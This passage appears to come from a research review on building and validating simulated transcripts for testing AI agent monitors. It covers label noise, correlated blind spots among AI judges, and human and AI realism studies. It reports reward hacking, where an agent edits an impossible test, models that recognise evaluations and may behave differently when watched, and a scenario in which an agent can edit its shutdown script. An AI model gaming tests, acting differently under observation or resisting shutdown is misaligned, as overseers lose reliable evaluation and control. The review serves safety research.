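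The grading compares the workspace before and after the agent's session, also without using a language model, so an email counts only if it reached the right mailboxes. This method can't yet label transcripts for a monitor, because an agent that promotes Run B may have made an honest mistake. Somebody would first have to define which departures from the correct outcome count as misbehaviour.

Some computed answers become outdated during the test because agents complete several tasks in the same workspace, and one task can change the records that another depends on. In each run of 120 tasks, Chen and colleagues excluded between zero and seven for this reason. Counting these tasks as failures would have been unfair, but they were excluded only if the agent did not pass, so the exclusions can only raise the average. With seven exclusions, a score of 0.61 over all the tasks would become 0.65.

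A coincidence in the simulated company can also lower a sensible agent's score. In one case, a colleague sent an employee two requests on the same day, each with a different rule for which invoices to send. The benchmark treats these as separate tasks, but GPT-6 Luna took them for conflicting instructions. It asked which rule applied, as many people would have, and scored zero on both. Stopping to ask ended 28.9% of the attempts at tasks in business systems, which Chen and colleagues attribute to pairs of requests that often concern the same account.

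### When a language model runs the environment

Many simulations use a model instead of a program to produce the tools' replies. *OCCUBENCH* (Hu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested agents this way on 382 professional tasks, such as hospital triage and customs processing. The simulator receives a starting state and a description of the tools, and must then keep the simulated world consistent by itself. Another model compares the finished transcript with a list of criteria and decides whether the agent passed.

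Hu and colleagues describe three tasks that Claude Opus 4.6 passed when Gemini 3 Flash simulated the workplace and failed when GPT-5.2 did. In an emergency department, GPT-5.2 invented two empty rooms, and the agent moved a patient into one of them when the criteria required the room that had just been vacated. On a support desk, GPT-5.2 left the right specialist off a staff list, so the agent gave the ticket to a manager. In a shop, GPT-5.2 refused a return because the return period had expired, but Hu and colleagues say the task contained no such rule. They conclude that the agent's strategy was correct in all three tasks and that the simulator caused the failures.

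The published traces suggest that the agent was partly to blame. The instruction in the first task did include using the vacated room. In the second, the agent asked for staff of tier 3 or above and the missing specialist was tier 2, so an accurate list would have omitted the same person. In the third, the order record showed a 30-day return window and a delivery date in 2023, so a refusal was reasonable. Whoever was to blame, the criteria depended on conditions that the simulator did not produce.

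The same mismatch would make the labels in a monitor test unreliable. If a simulator contradicts itself about whether a manager approved a deletion, an honest agent's transcript can look like misbehaviour, and an AI judge may well label it that way.

How much such failures matter depends on the quality of the simulator and on whether the evaluator wants to measure absolute performance or rank agents. Hu and colleagues ran eight agents with three simulators and recorded which agent scored higher in each of the 28 possible pairs. The results with Gemini 3 Flash and Qwen 3.5 Plus as simulators matched for 24 pairs, and the agents completed an average of 67.9% of tasks with Gemini and 63.4% with Qwen. With GPT-5.2 as the simulator, average completion fell to 29.3%, but 21 pairs kept the order they had with Gemini, while six reversed and one tied. GPT-5.2 was also the best of the eight agents,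 so a model that performs a task well does not necessarily simulate it well.

Even the agreement on 24 pairs is weaker than it sounds. Hu and colleagues attribute the four reversals to small gaps between mid-ranked agents, but Kimi K2.5 led MiniMax M2.7 by ten points with one simulator and trailed it by two with the other. The comparison also favours Gemini 3 Flash, because the researchers had used only that simulator to check that the tasks were solvable.

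### Correct labels on errors that left no trace

A label can correctly describe what went into a run and still be useless for scoring a monitor. Boston, Hanson and colleagues (2026), in *Monitoring Agentic Systems Before They're Reliable*, generated financial documents for fictional manufacturing companies. For each of 100 companies, they made one clean set and one set with a single planted error, such as an invoice total that did not add up. Independent checks confirmed that every error was in the intended document and field. An AI system built to audit such documents processed these 200 sets and clean documents from 20 more companies. Eight simple monitors based on rules and statistics then read the records of all 220 runs.

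The monitors behaved the same way whether or not the documents contained an error. One monitor raised about 46 findings per run regardless of the documents' contents. The audit system was broken. It read every document as an invoice, and the component meant to compare documents received nothing to compare. It reported no problem with any document.

The planted errors had no effect on the monitors, which was detectable only because the labels were known. The monitors produced 10,453 findings in total, and someone who saw only those might have taken them as evidence about the documents. On real documents, where nobody knows which ones contain errors, the audit system's failure to report anything could just as well have meant that there was nothing to find. Comparing the paired clean and faulty sets ruled out both interpretations.

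A fault in the simulator itself left stray system files in the folders, which doubled the expected number of documents from 10 to 20. One monitor reported missing documents in all 220 runs, and those reports made up 220 of the 243 findings that the researchers' rules sent to a human.

Boston and colleagues studied one system with two defects that affected every document equally. They expect a defect that affects only some inputs to hide only some of the errors. Their paired design, which runs the same task with and without the misbehaviour, is useful beyond this case because it shows whether the transcripts differ at all. If a well-informed reader can't tell them apart, the monitor's score on them is meaningless.

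### Wrong labels usually make a monitor look worse

Suppose a developer has 1,000 transcripts labelled "misbehaving", but in 100 of them the agent ignored its harmful instruction and did honest work. The monitor catches 90% of real misbehaviour and wrongly flags 1% of benign transcripts, so it flags 810 of the 900 real cases and one of the 100 benign ones. The developer counts 811 flags out of 1,000 and reports a detection rate of 81.1% instead of 90%.

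If *e* is the share of these labels that are wrong, and *D* and *F* are again the true detection rate and false alarm rate, then

measured detection rate = (1 − *e*)*D* + *eF*.

A perfect monitor would score only 90% on this test. A developer who tried to raise the score above 90% would be training the monitor to flag honest work.

Label errors among the benign transcripts cause a larger proportional error, because the false alarm rate is so low. If 1% of the transcripts labelled "benign" contain misbehaviour, the same monitor's measured false alarm rate is 0.99 × 1% + 0.01 × 90% = 1.89%, almost twice the true rate.

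An AI judge that searches for rare cases will be wrong about a large share of the items it marks, even if it seldom errs overall. *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy Violating Content with ML Assisted Sampling* (2026) calculates this effect for content that breaks a platform's rules. If one item in 1,000 breaks them, a judge that finds 90% of the violations and wrongly marks 0.1% of everything else will be wrong about roughly half of the items it marks. A developer who used such a judge to collect examples of misbehaviour from production logs would measure a detection rate of about 43% for the monitor above.

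All these calculations assume that the monitor and the source of the labels err independently. Foody (2023), in *Challenges in the real world use of classification accuracy metrics*, explains that independent errors in the labels usually make a classifier look less accurate than it is. When the classifier and the labels have a strong tendency to err on the same cases, the classifier looks more accurate than it is.

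### Shared blind spots make it look better

Now suppose that 1,000 transcripts contain real misbehaviour and the monitor would catch 700 of them, a detection rate of 70%. Before the test, an AI filter discards the transcripts in which it can't find the misbehaviour, to remove failed runs like the ones in the first example. The filter tends to miss the same misbehaviour as the monitor, so it discards 200 of the 300 transcripts that the monitor would miss. The monitor then catches 700 of the remaining 800, and the developer reports a detection rate of 87.5%.

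All 800 remaining transcripts are labelled correctly, so checking them by hand would not reveal the problem, which is that the filter discarded 200 others. If the filter had relabelled those 200 as "benign" instead, the monitor's false alarm rate would also have looked slightly better.

The filter can also change which monitor scores higher. A second monitor might also catch 700 of the 1,000 cases, but with misses unrelated to the filter's. It would have caught about 140 of the 200 discarded cases, so it catches about 560 of the 800 that remain and still scores 70%. The monitor that resembles the filter therefore scores 17.5 points higher, even though both catch the same number of the original cases.

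The generator, judge and monitor are most likely to share blind spots when they are the same model or related models. In the Gloom pipeline, Claude Sonnet 4.5 played the agent, the tools and the judge, and the researchers also used it as a monitor. In such a setup, the model generates only some kinds of misbehaviour, the judge keeps only those it recognises, and the monitor is tested on only the cases that the judge kept. *Preference Leakage* (2025) describes a similar problem in training. A judge gives inflated scores to a model trained on synthetic data if the judge is related to the model that generated the data. That result concerns the quality of answers, so it can't be used to estimate the size of the effect in monitors, but it gives developers a reason not to use one family of models at every stage.

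A medical example shows how large the effect can be. *A Meta-Analysis of Typhoid Diagnostic Accuracy Studies* constructs a case in which a new test that detects 80% of cases is compared with an older test that detects only half but never raises a false alarm. The comparison gives the correct figure of 80% if the two tests miss patients independently, but 96% if their results among the ill have a correlation of 0.4. In a simulation by Foody, a classifier no better than a coin toss got a fairly high score when its errors coincided with those in the labels.

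Statistical corrections don't solve this. *Comparative diagnostic accuracy studies with an imperfect reference standard* compared several methods for correcting a test's measured accuracy. The methods were designed for independent errors, and all of them performed poorly when the errors were correlated.

A developer who doesn't know how much the errors overlap can report a range instead. *Impact of Label Noise from Large Language Models Generated Annotations* (2025) does this for diagnostic models scored against labels written by a language model, using the best and worst cases for the overlap to set the range. In the first example above, a developer who knows that 100 of the 1,000 labels are wrong, but not which ones, can say the true detection rate is between 79% and 90.1%. In the second, the range is 70% to 90%, if the developer kept the discarded transcripts and found out that 200 of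 them were real cases.

### Giving the filter facts that the monitor lacks

*Constitutional Black-Box Monitoring for Scheming in LLM Agents* makes the argument about filters and shared blind spots. It also proposes one remedy, the "privileged verifier", in which the filter receives the plan that the agent was supposed to carry out. The filter then only has to confirm that the transcript contains the misbehaviour, rather than discover it, so it should discard fewer subtle cases.

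This takes almost no effort when the evaluators wrote the plan, but no plan exists for real production logs. Telling a filter what to look for can also bias it towards finding it. Gloom tells its judge to accept well-hidden misbehaviour as long as it is present, and a judge that expects misbehaviour may label a run as misbehaviour when the agent only came close. That would reduce the second kind of error and increase the first. A stricter filter has the reverse effect. STRIDE kept only transcripts with a perfect score on every criterion, which gives clean labels but may remove the borderline cases on which monitors differ.

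The inside information is also only as reliable as its source. In STRIDE, the model that wrote a transcript listed the messages in which the misbehaviour supposedly occurs. In OrgForge-IT, the information would come from the program's log.

### Checks that run in the sandbox

A program that inspects the sandbox after a run doesn't read the transcript, so it is unlikely to share the monitor's blind spots. The ControlArena data in the same study uses such checks. If an agent's task was to add an unauthorised account, for example, the program could check whether that account exists. Evaluators need a working sandbox and a separate check for every harmful task, so this method only covers harm that leaves a definite trace, such as a changed file. A program can't easily verify that an agent gave a user misleading advice.

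The larger problem is that the check can't classify some runs. An agent that tried the harmful task and failed may leave the sandbox in the same state as one that ignored it. The researchers therefore excluded every run in which the agent had a harmful task and did not complete it, about 49% of the runs with such a task. They call this decision conservative, and it is conservative for the accuracy of the labels. But the detection rate covers only successful misbehaviour, while a monitor in real use should also flag attempts.

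The resulting bias could go in either direction. Failed attempts might be clumsier and easier to spot, or they might end so early that there is little to see. If a monitor flagged 80% of the remaining runs, and every excluded run was a genuine attempt, its detection rate across both groups could be anywhere from about 41% to 90%. The true range is narrower because some agents in the excluded runs did ignore the task, but the check doesn't show how many. Evaluators could sort the excluded runs by hand and report the detection rate on failed attempts separately. The researchers suggest that verified failed attempts could be difficult test cases in future, although they consider them hard to identify reliably.

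### Judges from different model families

A panel of AI judges is cheap compared with a sandbox, and drawing the judges from different companies seems an obvious way to avoid shared blind spots. It helps less than one would expect. If *n* judges make errors with an average correlation of *ρ* between any two of them, they are worth only about

*n* / (1 + (*n* − 1)*ρ*)

independent judges. *SynthAVE* (2026) applied this formula to 21 combinations of model and prompt that checked labels for online shopping. The average correlation was 0.36, so the 21 judges were worth about 2.6 independent ones. Errors correlated at 0.53 within a model family and 0.34 across families. Switching to another family therefore does more than rewriting the prompt, but at a correlation of 0.34 even an unlimited number of judges would be worth fewer than three.

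In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026), a panel of nine judges was equivalent to 2.18 independent ones, and all nine were wrong on 51 of 1,000 items. Independent judges with the same error rates would all have been wrong on fewer than one item. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) found that a panel of ten was equivalent to 3.51 independent judges, and that changing the model family, prompt style or training seed did not eliminate the shared errors. None of these panels read agent transcripts, where the correlations could be higher or lower. But a unanimous panel is much weaker evidence than the same number of independent votes would be.

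The rule for combining the judges' votes also affects the result. If a developer admits a transcript only when all the judges agree that it contains misbehaviour, the labels become more accurate, but the test loses its hard cases, and the measured detection rate rises for the same reason as in the second example.

### Human audits

People can read a random sample of the transcripts and correct the measured rates for the label errors they find. Suppose auditors read 200 of the 1,000 transcripts in the first example and find that 20 are actually benign. The 95% confidence interval for the share of wrong labels is about 7% to 15%. Correcting the measured 81.1% for this gives a detection rate between roughly 87% and 95%, and allowing for chance in the test itself would widen that range. To narrow it, auditors would have to read more transcripts, and agent transcripts can be very long.

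The benign labels need a bigger audit. If auditors read 300 transcripts labelled "benign" and find no misbehaviour, up to 1% of the benign labels could still be wrong. A monitor that detects 90% of misbehaviour would flag most of the mislabelled transcripts, and those correct detections would be counted as false alarms. This could add up to 0.9 percentage points to its measured false alarm rate, which is more than many developers could tolerate in total.

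The sample must include transcripts that the filter discarded, or the audit can't detect the second kind of error. So developers have to keep the discarded transcripts and record why each one was removed.

Auditors make mistakes too. Foody cites expert disagreement of up to 25% in some medical research and about 30% in interpreting satellite images. *From Self-Confidence to Statistical Accuracy* (2026) points out that checking an AI judge against human labels measures its agreement with the humans, not its accuracy. A developer who knows the humans' error rates can correct for them, but the correction again assumes that the humans and the judge don't tend to err on the same cases. They probably do when the misbehaviour is subtle, at least if both see only the transcript. Auditors should therefore also see the agent's instructions, the program's log or the final state of the sandbox, whichever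 the simulation can provide.

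## Asking human experts whether simulated activity looks real

People who check the labels on simulated records can also judge whether the activity looks like real work. *Chimera* (Yu, Xie and colleagues, 2026) asked security experts to judge the realism of three simulated organisations in which language models play the employees. This is the simulation that Flynt contrasted with OrgForge-IT.

Each organisation has 20 employees and runs for a simulated month. A technology company develops a shooter game, a financial firm designs an arbitrage fund, and a medical institution collects health records and analyses flu trends. Two agents play each employee, one planning the work and the other carrying it out with a command line, a browser and file tools. Every employee has a role and a personality type. The employees agree on monthly and weekly plans, write their own daily schedules and revise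 them after talking to colleagues. They write a summary at the end of each day, which the models read the next day so that the work continues sensibly.

Some of the employees are attackers who also keep up their normal work. Across the three organisations, they carry out 15 attacks modelled on real cases, such as stealing source code. Software records everyone's logins, emails, web browsing and file operations, along with network traffic and system calls, and labels the attacks automatically.

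Insider-threat detectors, like agent monitors, look for rare misuse by somebody with legitimate access, and real records are hard to get in both fields. But Chimera uses language models to imitate people, whereas a test of an agent monitor can run the actual agent and simulate only its surroundings. When Yu and colleagues used DeepSeek V3, the simulated employees often worked late into the night because they kept refining the same document without finishing. This would be strange in an office worker but could be quite realistic for an AI agent. Agent transcripts also contain instructions and often reasoning, which logs of human work lack.

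### The ratings

Yu and colleagues recruited five experts from universities and security companies, each with at least five years of experience in security and AI. The experts rated entries from Chimera and two older datasets. *TWOS* (2017) contains the activity of 24 students who played rival companies in a five-day competition, which rewarded both normal and malicious behaviour. The CERT dataset comes from a simulator that uses rules and statistical models instead of people or language models.

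The experts saw 100 log entries from each dataset, half of them benign and half from attacks. They used five-point scales to rate statements about the entries, for example that the timing fitted a typical working day or that the log came from a real production environment.

| Dataset | Source of the activity | Mean realism rating |
|---|---|---|
| Chimera | Language models | 4.20 |
| TWOS | Students in a competition | 4.25 |
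| CERT | Rules and statistical models | 1.78 |

The experts gave less than top marks even to TWOS, which records activity by real people, so Chimera's score of 4.20 out of 5 does not necessarily mean that they noticed something wrong.

TWOS records a student competition rather than a real workplace. Yu and colleagues reprint one of its emails, which no ordinary employer would send, telling a team when its "Wild card period" begins and urging it to use its minutes well. The experts still gave the dataset an average of 4.25, even though one of the statements they rated was that the log came from a real production environment. They may have rated that statement lower than the others, or they may have been easy to convince. Either way, the result shows that Chimera looked about as real as data from a student competition, which is weaker evidence of realism than looking as real as data from a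 company.

The average also combines benign entries with attacks. A score of 4.20 could come from 4.2 for both, or from 4.7 for the benign entries and 3.7 for the attacks. The second case would be worse for anyone using the data to estimate a detection rate.

### What an alpha of 0.87 means

Yu and colleagues report that the experts agreed closely, with a Krippendorff's alpha of 0.87. This statistic is

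*α* = 1 − *D*ₒ / *D*ₑ

where *D*ₒ is the average disagreement between two experts about the same entry, and *D*ₑ is the average disagreement between two ratings picked at random from the whole study. For ratings on a scale, researchers often measure disagreement as the squared difference. An alpha of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means that the experts agreed no more than chance would produce.

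Alpha depends heavily on how much the rated items differ. Suppose the experts had no shared view of which Chimera entries looked more real than others. Each expert rates Chimera and TWOS entries 4 or 5 at random, and CERT entries 1 or 2, in proportions that match the published averages. The average squared difference would then be about 0.35 between two ratings of the same entry and about 3.0 between two ratings from anywhere in the study, giving an alpha of 0.88.

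Yu and colleagues give only one alpha, presumably for all the datasets together, so it could mostly reflect a shared opinion that CERT looks fake. An alpha for the Chimera entries alone would show whether the experts agreed about those, but not whether they were right.

### More complex is not closer to real

Yu and colleagues also compared the logs statistically. Activity in Chimera rises in the morning, dips at lunchtime and falls off in the evening, as one would expect in an office. They then calculated the entropy of each user's actions,

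*H* = −Σ *p*(*a*) log *p*(*a*)

where *p*(*a*) is the share of the user's actions that are of kind *a*. Somebody who only ever sends emails has an entropy of 0, while somebody who divides their actions equally among eight kinds has an entropy of 3 bits. CERT users average 2.12 bits. Yu and colleagues report that Chimera's users have a higher entropy, which they take as a sign of richer behaviour, but they give no figure for TWOS.

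For a third measure, they compressed each user's log with gzip, a common file-compression program, and calculated

*C* = 1 − (compressed size / original size).

Chimera scored 77.9%, CERT 41.2% and TWOS 21.6%. Yu and colleagues interpret a high score as varied, non-repetitive behaviour. But under their formula, a repetitive log scores close to 100% because it compresses to almost nothing. Either the formula contains a misprint or the interpretation is backwards.

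In both cases the activity of real people, recorded in TWOS, has the lowest score. Chimera scores 56.3 points higher than TWOS, while CERT scores only 19.6 points higher. If TWOS is the standard, as it was in the rating study, then CERT is the more realistic simulation by this measure.

That conclusion would also be unsafe, because the datasets use different log formats and TWOS has random-looking codes in place of names and times, which affect how well the logs compress. A five-day competition may also be more or less repetitive than a month of office work. A simulation can be too varied as well as too repetitive, so complexity is evidence of realism only if somebody knows how complex the real activity is.

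### Harder is not more realistic either

Yu and colleagues then trained four detectors on part of each dataset and tested them on another part. They report F1 scores, which are the harmonic mean of precision and the detection rate.

| Detector | Chimera, technology | Chimera, finance | Chimera, medical | CERT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SVM | 0.744 | 0.691 | 0.717 | 0.907 |
| CNN | 0.808 | 0.809 | 0.817 | 0.924 |
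| GCN | 0.699 | 0.707 | 0.702 | 0.935 |
| DS-IID | 0.823 | 0.786 | 0.819 | 0.955 |

All four detectors did worse on Chimera, and Yu and colleagues conclude that it is the more challenging and realistic benchmark. The scores support only the claim that it is more challenging. An evaluator could make CERT harder by randomly swapping some of its labels or adding attacks that leave no trace in the logs, without making it resemble a real company. Real attacks could even be easier to detect than simulated ones if real insiders are careless.

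Yu and colleagues do not report the detectors' scores on TWOS, which would have been a useful comparison. If those scores had also been around 0.75, Chimera would at least have been as difficult for the detectors as the activity of real people.

F1 also depends on how common attacks are in the test. A detector that catches 90% of attacks and wrongly flags 10% of benign cases has an F1 score of 0.90 when half the cases are attacks, but 0.78 when a fifth are. Two datasets can therefore produce different F1 scores partly because they contain different proportions of attacks. In one set of tests, three detectors trained on CERT flagged every case from Chimera and had a precision of 30%, so 30% of those cases must have been attacks, a higher proportion than all but a very few employers would see.

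One of the CERT scores is also uncertain, because elsewhere in the same paper DS-IID's F1 score on CERT is 0.824 instead of 0.955. If the lower figure is correct, CERT was about as hard for this detector as Chimera's technology company, where it scored 0.823.

### What experts cannot see in single entries

An expert who reads log entries one at a time cannot notice that they contradict each other. An employee might delete a file on Tuesday and edit it on Thursday, and each entry would look normal on its own. Yu and colleagues sometimes call the rated items "snippets", so the experts may have seen a few lines of context, but they did not read an employee's log for the whole month.

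Rating single entries also doesn't test whether events happen at a realistic rate. Yu and colleagues state that Chimera contains 0.2 billion logins and 0.6 billion email records. For 60 employees, that is about 3.3 million logins and ten million emails per person in a month. These figures may be a mistake, because elsewhere the paper gives an average of about 6,600 events for a whole company, apparently per day. If they are correct, the simulated employees are far too active to be realistic, but an expert could still have given every sampled entry a 5.

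The choice of language model changed these frequencies. With identical prompts, GPT-4o produced about eight times as much communication between employees as Gemini 2.0 Flash. Yu and colleagues consider GPT-4o the best of the three models they tried and describe its logs as the most diverse and communicative. Without a real company for comparison, nobody can tell which amount is closer to normal.

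Redaction causes the opposite error by making real records look fake. The TWOS email about the wild card period gives its starting time as a string of random letters and digits. Companies that let outsiders read production logs would probably have to remove names and secrets in a similar way. An expert could then recognise the real transcripts by their gaps, or rate them as less realistic because they are fragmentary. Evaluators can avoid this by redacting the simulated transcripts in the same way before the comparison.

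A dataset can be a bad test even if every entry is convincing. The *System for Prediction and Early Detection of Insider Attacks (SPEDIA) Dataset* (2025) combines attacks by real participants with simulated benign activity. A detector could do well on such data by distinguishing people from software, without learning anything about attacks.

### Realistic enough for which detector?

The experts' main complaint about CERT was that its content was random and nearly meaningless. One of its emails consists of sentences about a ballet. Glasser and Lindauer (2013) explain in *Bridging the Gap* where such text comes from. They generated insider-threat data for a US defence research programme and expected some of the detectors to sort text by topic, so they filled the emails with words, and later whole sentences, from Wikipedia articles on chosen topics. The ballet email is realistic enough for testing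 a program that recognises topics, but useless for testing one that looks for angry employees.

Glasser and Lindauer argue that synthetic data is realistic only in the respects that somebody has specified, built in and tested. Which respects matter depends on the system under test. They give the example of made-up census forms. Nonsense words in the right boxes are good enough for testing whether a machine can read handwriting, but testing software that checks a household's answers against each other requires answers that make sense together.

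By this standard, the Chimera ratings mostly concern the wrong things for the detectors in the same study. Those detectors used summaries of each user's daily activity, not the text of emails, so the ballet email may hardly have affected them, though an implausible number of emails could have. The experts could judge the text but not the daily totals. Their opinion of the emails would be more relevant to a monitor built on a language model, which reads the text itself.

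The data also disappointed its users in ways that an expert reading single entries probably would not have predicted. Glasser and Lindauer had deliberately added some inconsistencies, but the real data the programme later used was far messier, and its errors had different causes. Some errors come from the sensors that record the activity rather than from the people being recorded. A clean simulated entry does not look wrong, because real logs contain many clean entries too, but the simulation lacks the messier entries found in real logs.

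They also warn against using synthetic data to discover how malicious people behave. It can confirm that a detector finds the 0.1% of users who use USB drives most often, but not that those users are more likely to be malicious, because whoever built the simulation decided how malicious users behave. Similarly, a simulated test can show that a monitor detects when an agent switches off logging, but not that misbehaving agents tend to do so.

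Glasser and Lindauer chose most of their settings without access to comparable real data. For future datasets, they recommend modelling normal activity on real records and attacks on logs of real incidents, though they admit that such logs are rare or non-existent. Wallnau, Lindauer and colleagues (2014) later combined the two approaches in *Simulating Malicious Insiders in Real Host-Monitored User Data*.

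### Two older tests

More than fifty years ago, psychiatrists took part in a stricter kind of realism test, described in *A Resemblance Test for the Validation of a Computer Simulation* (Colby, Hilf and colleagues, 1971). The test evaluated a program that imitated a paranoid patient. Dozens of clinicians tried the program over about a year of its development, and all but three judged it to be paranoid. Those three diagnosed brain damage because the program gave irrelevant answers when it could not interpret a question. Colby and colleagues found such opinions helpful for improving the program but too informal and lenient to count as a test.

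In their experiment, each psychiatrist interviewed two patients by teletype, one human and one simulated, and rated how paranoid each was. The psychiatrists did not have to say which one was the program. Colby and colleagues advise against telling judges at the start that a simulation is involved, because judges then ask questions designed to expose the program instead of examining the patient. The researchers had also noticed that real people who joked or ignored the conventions of an interview were hard to distinguish from a program with a poor grasp of language.

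Lee Schruben proposed a similar test for simulation output in *Establishing the Credibility of Simulations* (1980). People who know the real system receive a shuffled set of real and simulated reports in the same format and try to tell them apart. If they succeed, they explain how, and the modellers use the explanation to improve the simulation. Reports can contain totals, so experts can notice errors that single log entries wouldn't reveal. For example, an IT manager could tell that a monthly report was simulated if it showed three million logins per employee.

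### A rating with nothing to compare it to

Many evaluators would find it easier to have experts rate only the simulation. *Can LLM Agents Resolve Service Failures?* (Ng, Hong and colleagues, 2026) reports such ratings for a simulator in which a language model plays a customer with a complaint and an AI agent tries to resolve it. Raters with at least two years of experience in the service industry read 200 of the dialogues and scored their realism at 4.12 out of 5 on average. Of the individual ratings, 85.6% were 4 or 5.

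Ng and colleagues report no ratings of real dialogues for comparison. The simulator would look excellent if the same people had rated real complaints 4.1, but noticeably artificial if they had rated them 4.8. The researchers had real dialogues available, since the benchmark's scenarios come from public complaints to companies on X. They describe the complaints as often too sparse for an interactive test and used a pipeline to fill in the missing background, so raters might have found the real complaints less convincing than the simulated ones.

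A high rating also doesn't show that an agent will treat the simulated customer as it would a real one. When Ng and colleagues replaced GPT-5 with DeepSeek-V4-Pro as the simulated customer, the GPT-5 agent's average compensation offer fell from $52.90 to $36.00. Chance is an unlikely explanation, because the average stayed between $49.40 and $54.70 in five runs with the original customer. The agent's overall quality score hardly changed, from 3.59 to 3.53. The simulator may therefore be good enough for judging how well this agent handles complaints, but not for predicting how much compensation it will offer.

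### Designing a better study

A study for an agent monitor could show experts pairs of whole transcripts, one real and one simulated, and ask which is real. Both should involve the same kind of task, be similar in length and be redacted in the same way. The result is a realism win rate, the share of pairs in which the expert mistakes the simulated transcript for the real one. If the experts can't tell the difference, the rate will be about 50%.

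A win rate well above 50% is also a sign of a problem. In *GPT-4 is judged more human than humans* (2024), people who read conversations but couldn't ask questions judged GPT-4 to be human more often than they judged the actual humans to be. Experts can likewise find a simulated transcript of office work more realistic than a real one, for example because everyone in it writes complete sentences and explains their decisions.

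The experts should be people who do the kind of work shown in the transcript, or who review flagged transcripts, for a living. A general security expert can probably tell whether a login looks normal, but it may take a database administrator to notice that a migration skipped the step everyone does first. There may be nobody with enough experience to judge simulated attacks, because few people have seen an AI agent seriously misbehave at work. Experts' ratings of simulated misbehaviour would therefore mostly measure whether it matches what they imagine.

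Whole transcripts take a long time to read. With 100 pairs, the 95% margin of error on a win rate near 50% is about ten percentage points, and halving it takes 400 pairs. At 20 minutes per transcript, reading 400 pairs takes about 270 hours. AI judges can compare many more pairs, but a small human study can still be worthwhile for finding faults. It provides little evidence that there are none, since with a 50% win rate from 20 pairs, the true rate could be anywhere from about 27% to 73%.

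Evaluators could also follow Colby and colleagues by first having reviewers do their normal job. They would mix real and simulated transcripts and ask reviewers to rate how suspicious each one is, without mentioning simulation. If reviewers find simulated benign work much less suspicious than real benign work, the simulation is probably too easy, and a monitor's measured false alarm rate may be too low. These ratings are more relevant to testing a monitor than answers to a question about realism.

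Colby and colleagues also describe a proposal by the psychologist Robert Abelson that could be adapted to the attacks. Evaluators would first show reviewers pairs of real transcripts, one of which contains misbehaviour, and measure how often they identify it correctly. They would then repeat the test with simulated misbehaviour instead. If reviewers are right 70% of the time with real cases and 90% with simulated ones, the simulated misbehaviour is too obvious. The method needs some real cases, but they don't have to be catastrophic. Anthropic's 52 records of agents overstepping their instructions could be a starting point.

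After these ratings, the evaluators can reveal that some transcripts were simulated, ask the reviewers which ones, and have them write down what gave the simulations away before learning the answers. Some clues are not worth fixing because they don't affect the monitor's scores. If reviewers recognise the simulation by its tidy file names and lack of failed commands, for example, the evaluators can change each feature separately and rerun the monitor. If changing the file names makes no difference to the scores but adding failed commands doubles the false alarm rate, they should add failed commands at a realistic frequency and can leave the file names as they are.

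## Asking AI models to tell simulated transcripts from real ones

Human experts need weeks to read a few hundred pairs of transcripts, so researchers also use AI models as judges. In *Measuring and improving coding audit realism with deployment resources*, Kissane, MacDiarmid and Roger (2026) used AI judges on transcripts from Petri, an open-source tool for finding misbehaviour in AI models. In Petri, a model called the auditor starts from a short description of a scenario and simulates everything around the agent, writing the system prompt (the agent's standing instructions), the user's messages and the output of every tool. Researchers mostly use Petri to study agents, but a monitor test needs the same kind of transcript, and evaluators can check its realism in the same way.

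The researchers pair each simulated transcript with every transcript in a set of real ones. A judge model is told that one transcript in each pair comes from a test and the other from a real user, and it ranks the two by how realistic they are. The simulated transcript's realism win rate is the share of pairs in which the judge ranks it higher. If there are 25 real transcripts and the judge ranks the simulated one above eight of them, its win rate is 32%. The simulation's win rate is the average over many simulated transcripts. Judges can favour whichever transcript comes first, so the order has to vary.

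### Ratings and stated suspicion

Kissane and colleagues tried a simpler method, showing the judge one transcript and asking for a rating from 0 (certainly a test) to 10 (certainly real). The ratings clustered around a few values, often near the extremes, which makes gradual improvements hard to see. The judge also confidently rated some real coding sessions as tests. In a paired comparison, a judge that finds every transcript suspicious still has to choose the more suspicious of the two.

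Another method is to count how often the agent says during a run that it might be in a test. This misses agents that recognise a test without saying so. *EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, 2026) cites earlier work in which models that don't reason in writing mentioned being tested in under 1% of runs, though their behaviour didn't clearly suggest they were unaware of it. In *Improving Evaluation Realism with Inference-Time Compute and Deployment Scaffolds*, Ahlqvist, Guan and colleagues (2026) therefore treat stated suspicion as a lower bound on evaluation awareness. They consider the win rate closer to an upper bound, since it measures what a model can notice when asked to look. An agent busy with a task may never consider whether it is being tested.

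Kissane and colleagues also tried hiding one simulated transcript among many real ones. This was expensive because agent transcripts are long, and the judge could pick out the simulated one for irrelevant reasons, such as its length.

### Real prompts, tools and code

The main experiment used five coding scenarios with ten runs each. In every scenario, the user asks the agent to fix a bug without changing the tests, but one test is impossible to pass. An agent that edits the test anyway is reward hacking, which means gaming the test instead of doing the task. When the auditor invented everything itself, the win rate was 4.6%. It rose to 32.8% when Kissane and colleagues gave the auditor a library of real system prompts, tool definitions and codebases to copy or adapt. Ratings also improved, and stated suspicion fell.

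With the real material, the judge's written reasoning described transcripts as "too clean" much less often, and mentioned artificial pressure or odd user behaviour less often. It mentioned inconsistent tool results slightly more often, probably because the auditor had a more complicated environment to keep track of. These changes could make a monitor test worse overall, because tidy files may hardly affect a monitor's scores, whereas contradictory tool results can make an honest agent look guilty.

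The agent, Claude Sonnet 4.5, did not reward hack significantly more or less often in the more realistic runs. An older model, Claude Sonnet 3.7, reward hacked slightly more often in them, but with wide error bars. This is mildly reassuring for anyone who has collected examples of misbehaviour in unrealistic environments. However, the judge still identified the test in two thirds of the pairs, and Kissane and colleagues suggest that models might change their behaviour only when they are almost certain which situation they are in. The experiment measured only how often the agent cheated. A monitor's detection rate depends on how the agent cheats, for example whether it admits to having edited the test, and that could change while the frequency stays the same.

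The 50 simulated transcripts and 25 real ones make 1,250 pairs, but all 25 real transcripts came from the first author's own use of Claude Code. A judge might therefore partly be recognising one researcher's habits, and adding more simulated transcripts would not make the real ones more representative.

### An implausible task in a convincing environment

The same library of real material barely helped in a scenario where the agent is alerted that a newer model is about to replace it and can edit the script that will shut it down. Even with the library, the win rate was near 0%. Rewriting the scenario so that the alert interrupted a long research project instead of a series of small exercises raised the win rate to 15.0%. Adding the library to the rewritten scenario raised it only to 19.3%.

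*UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (Souly, Kirk and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes two reasons for suspicion that explain this pattern. Environment-driven suspicion comes from flaws in the simulation, such as tool output that looks invented. Task-driven suspicion comes from what the agent has to do, so even a perfect copy of a company's systems would not remove it.

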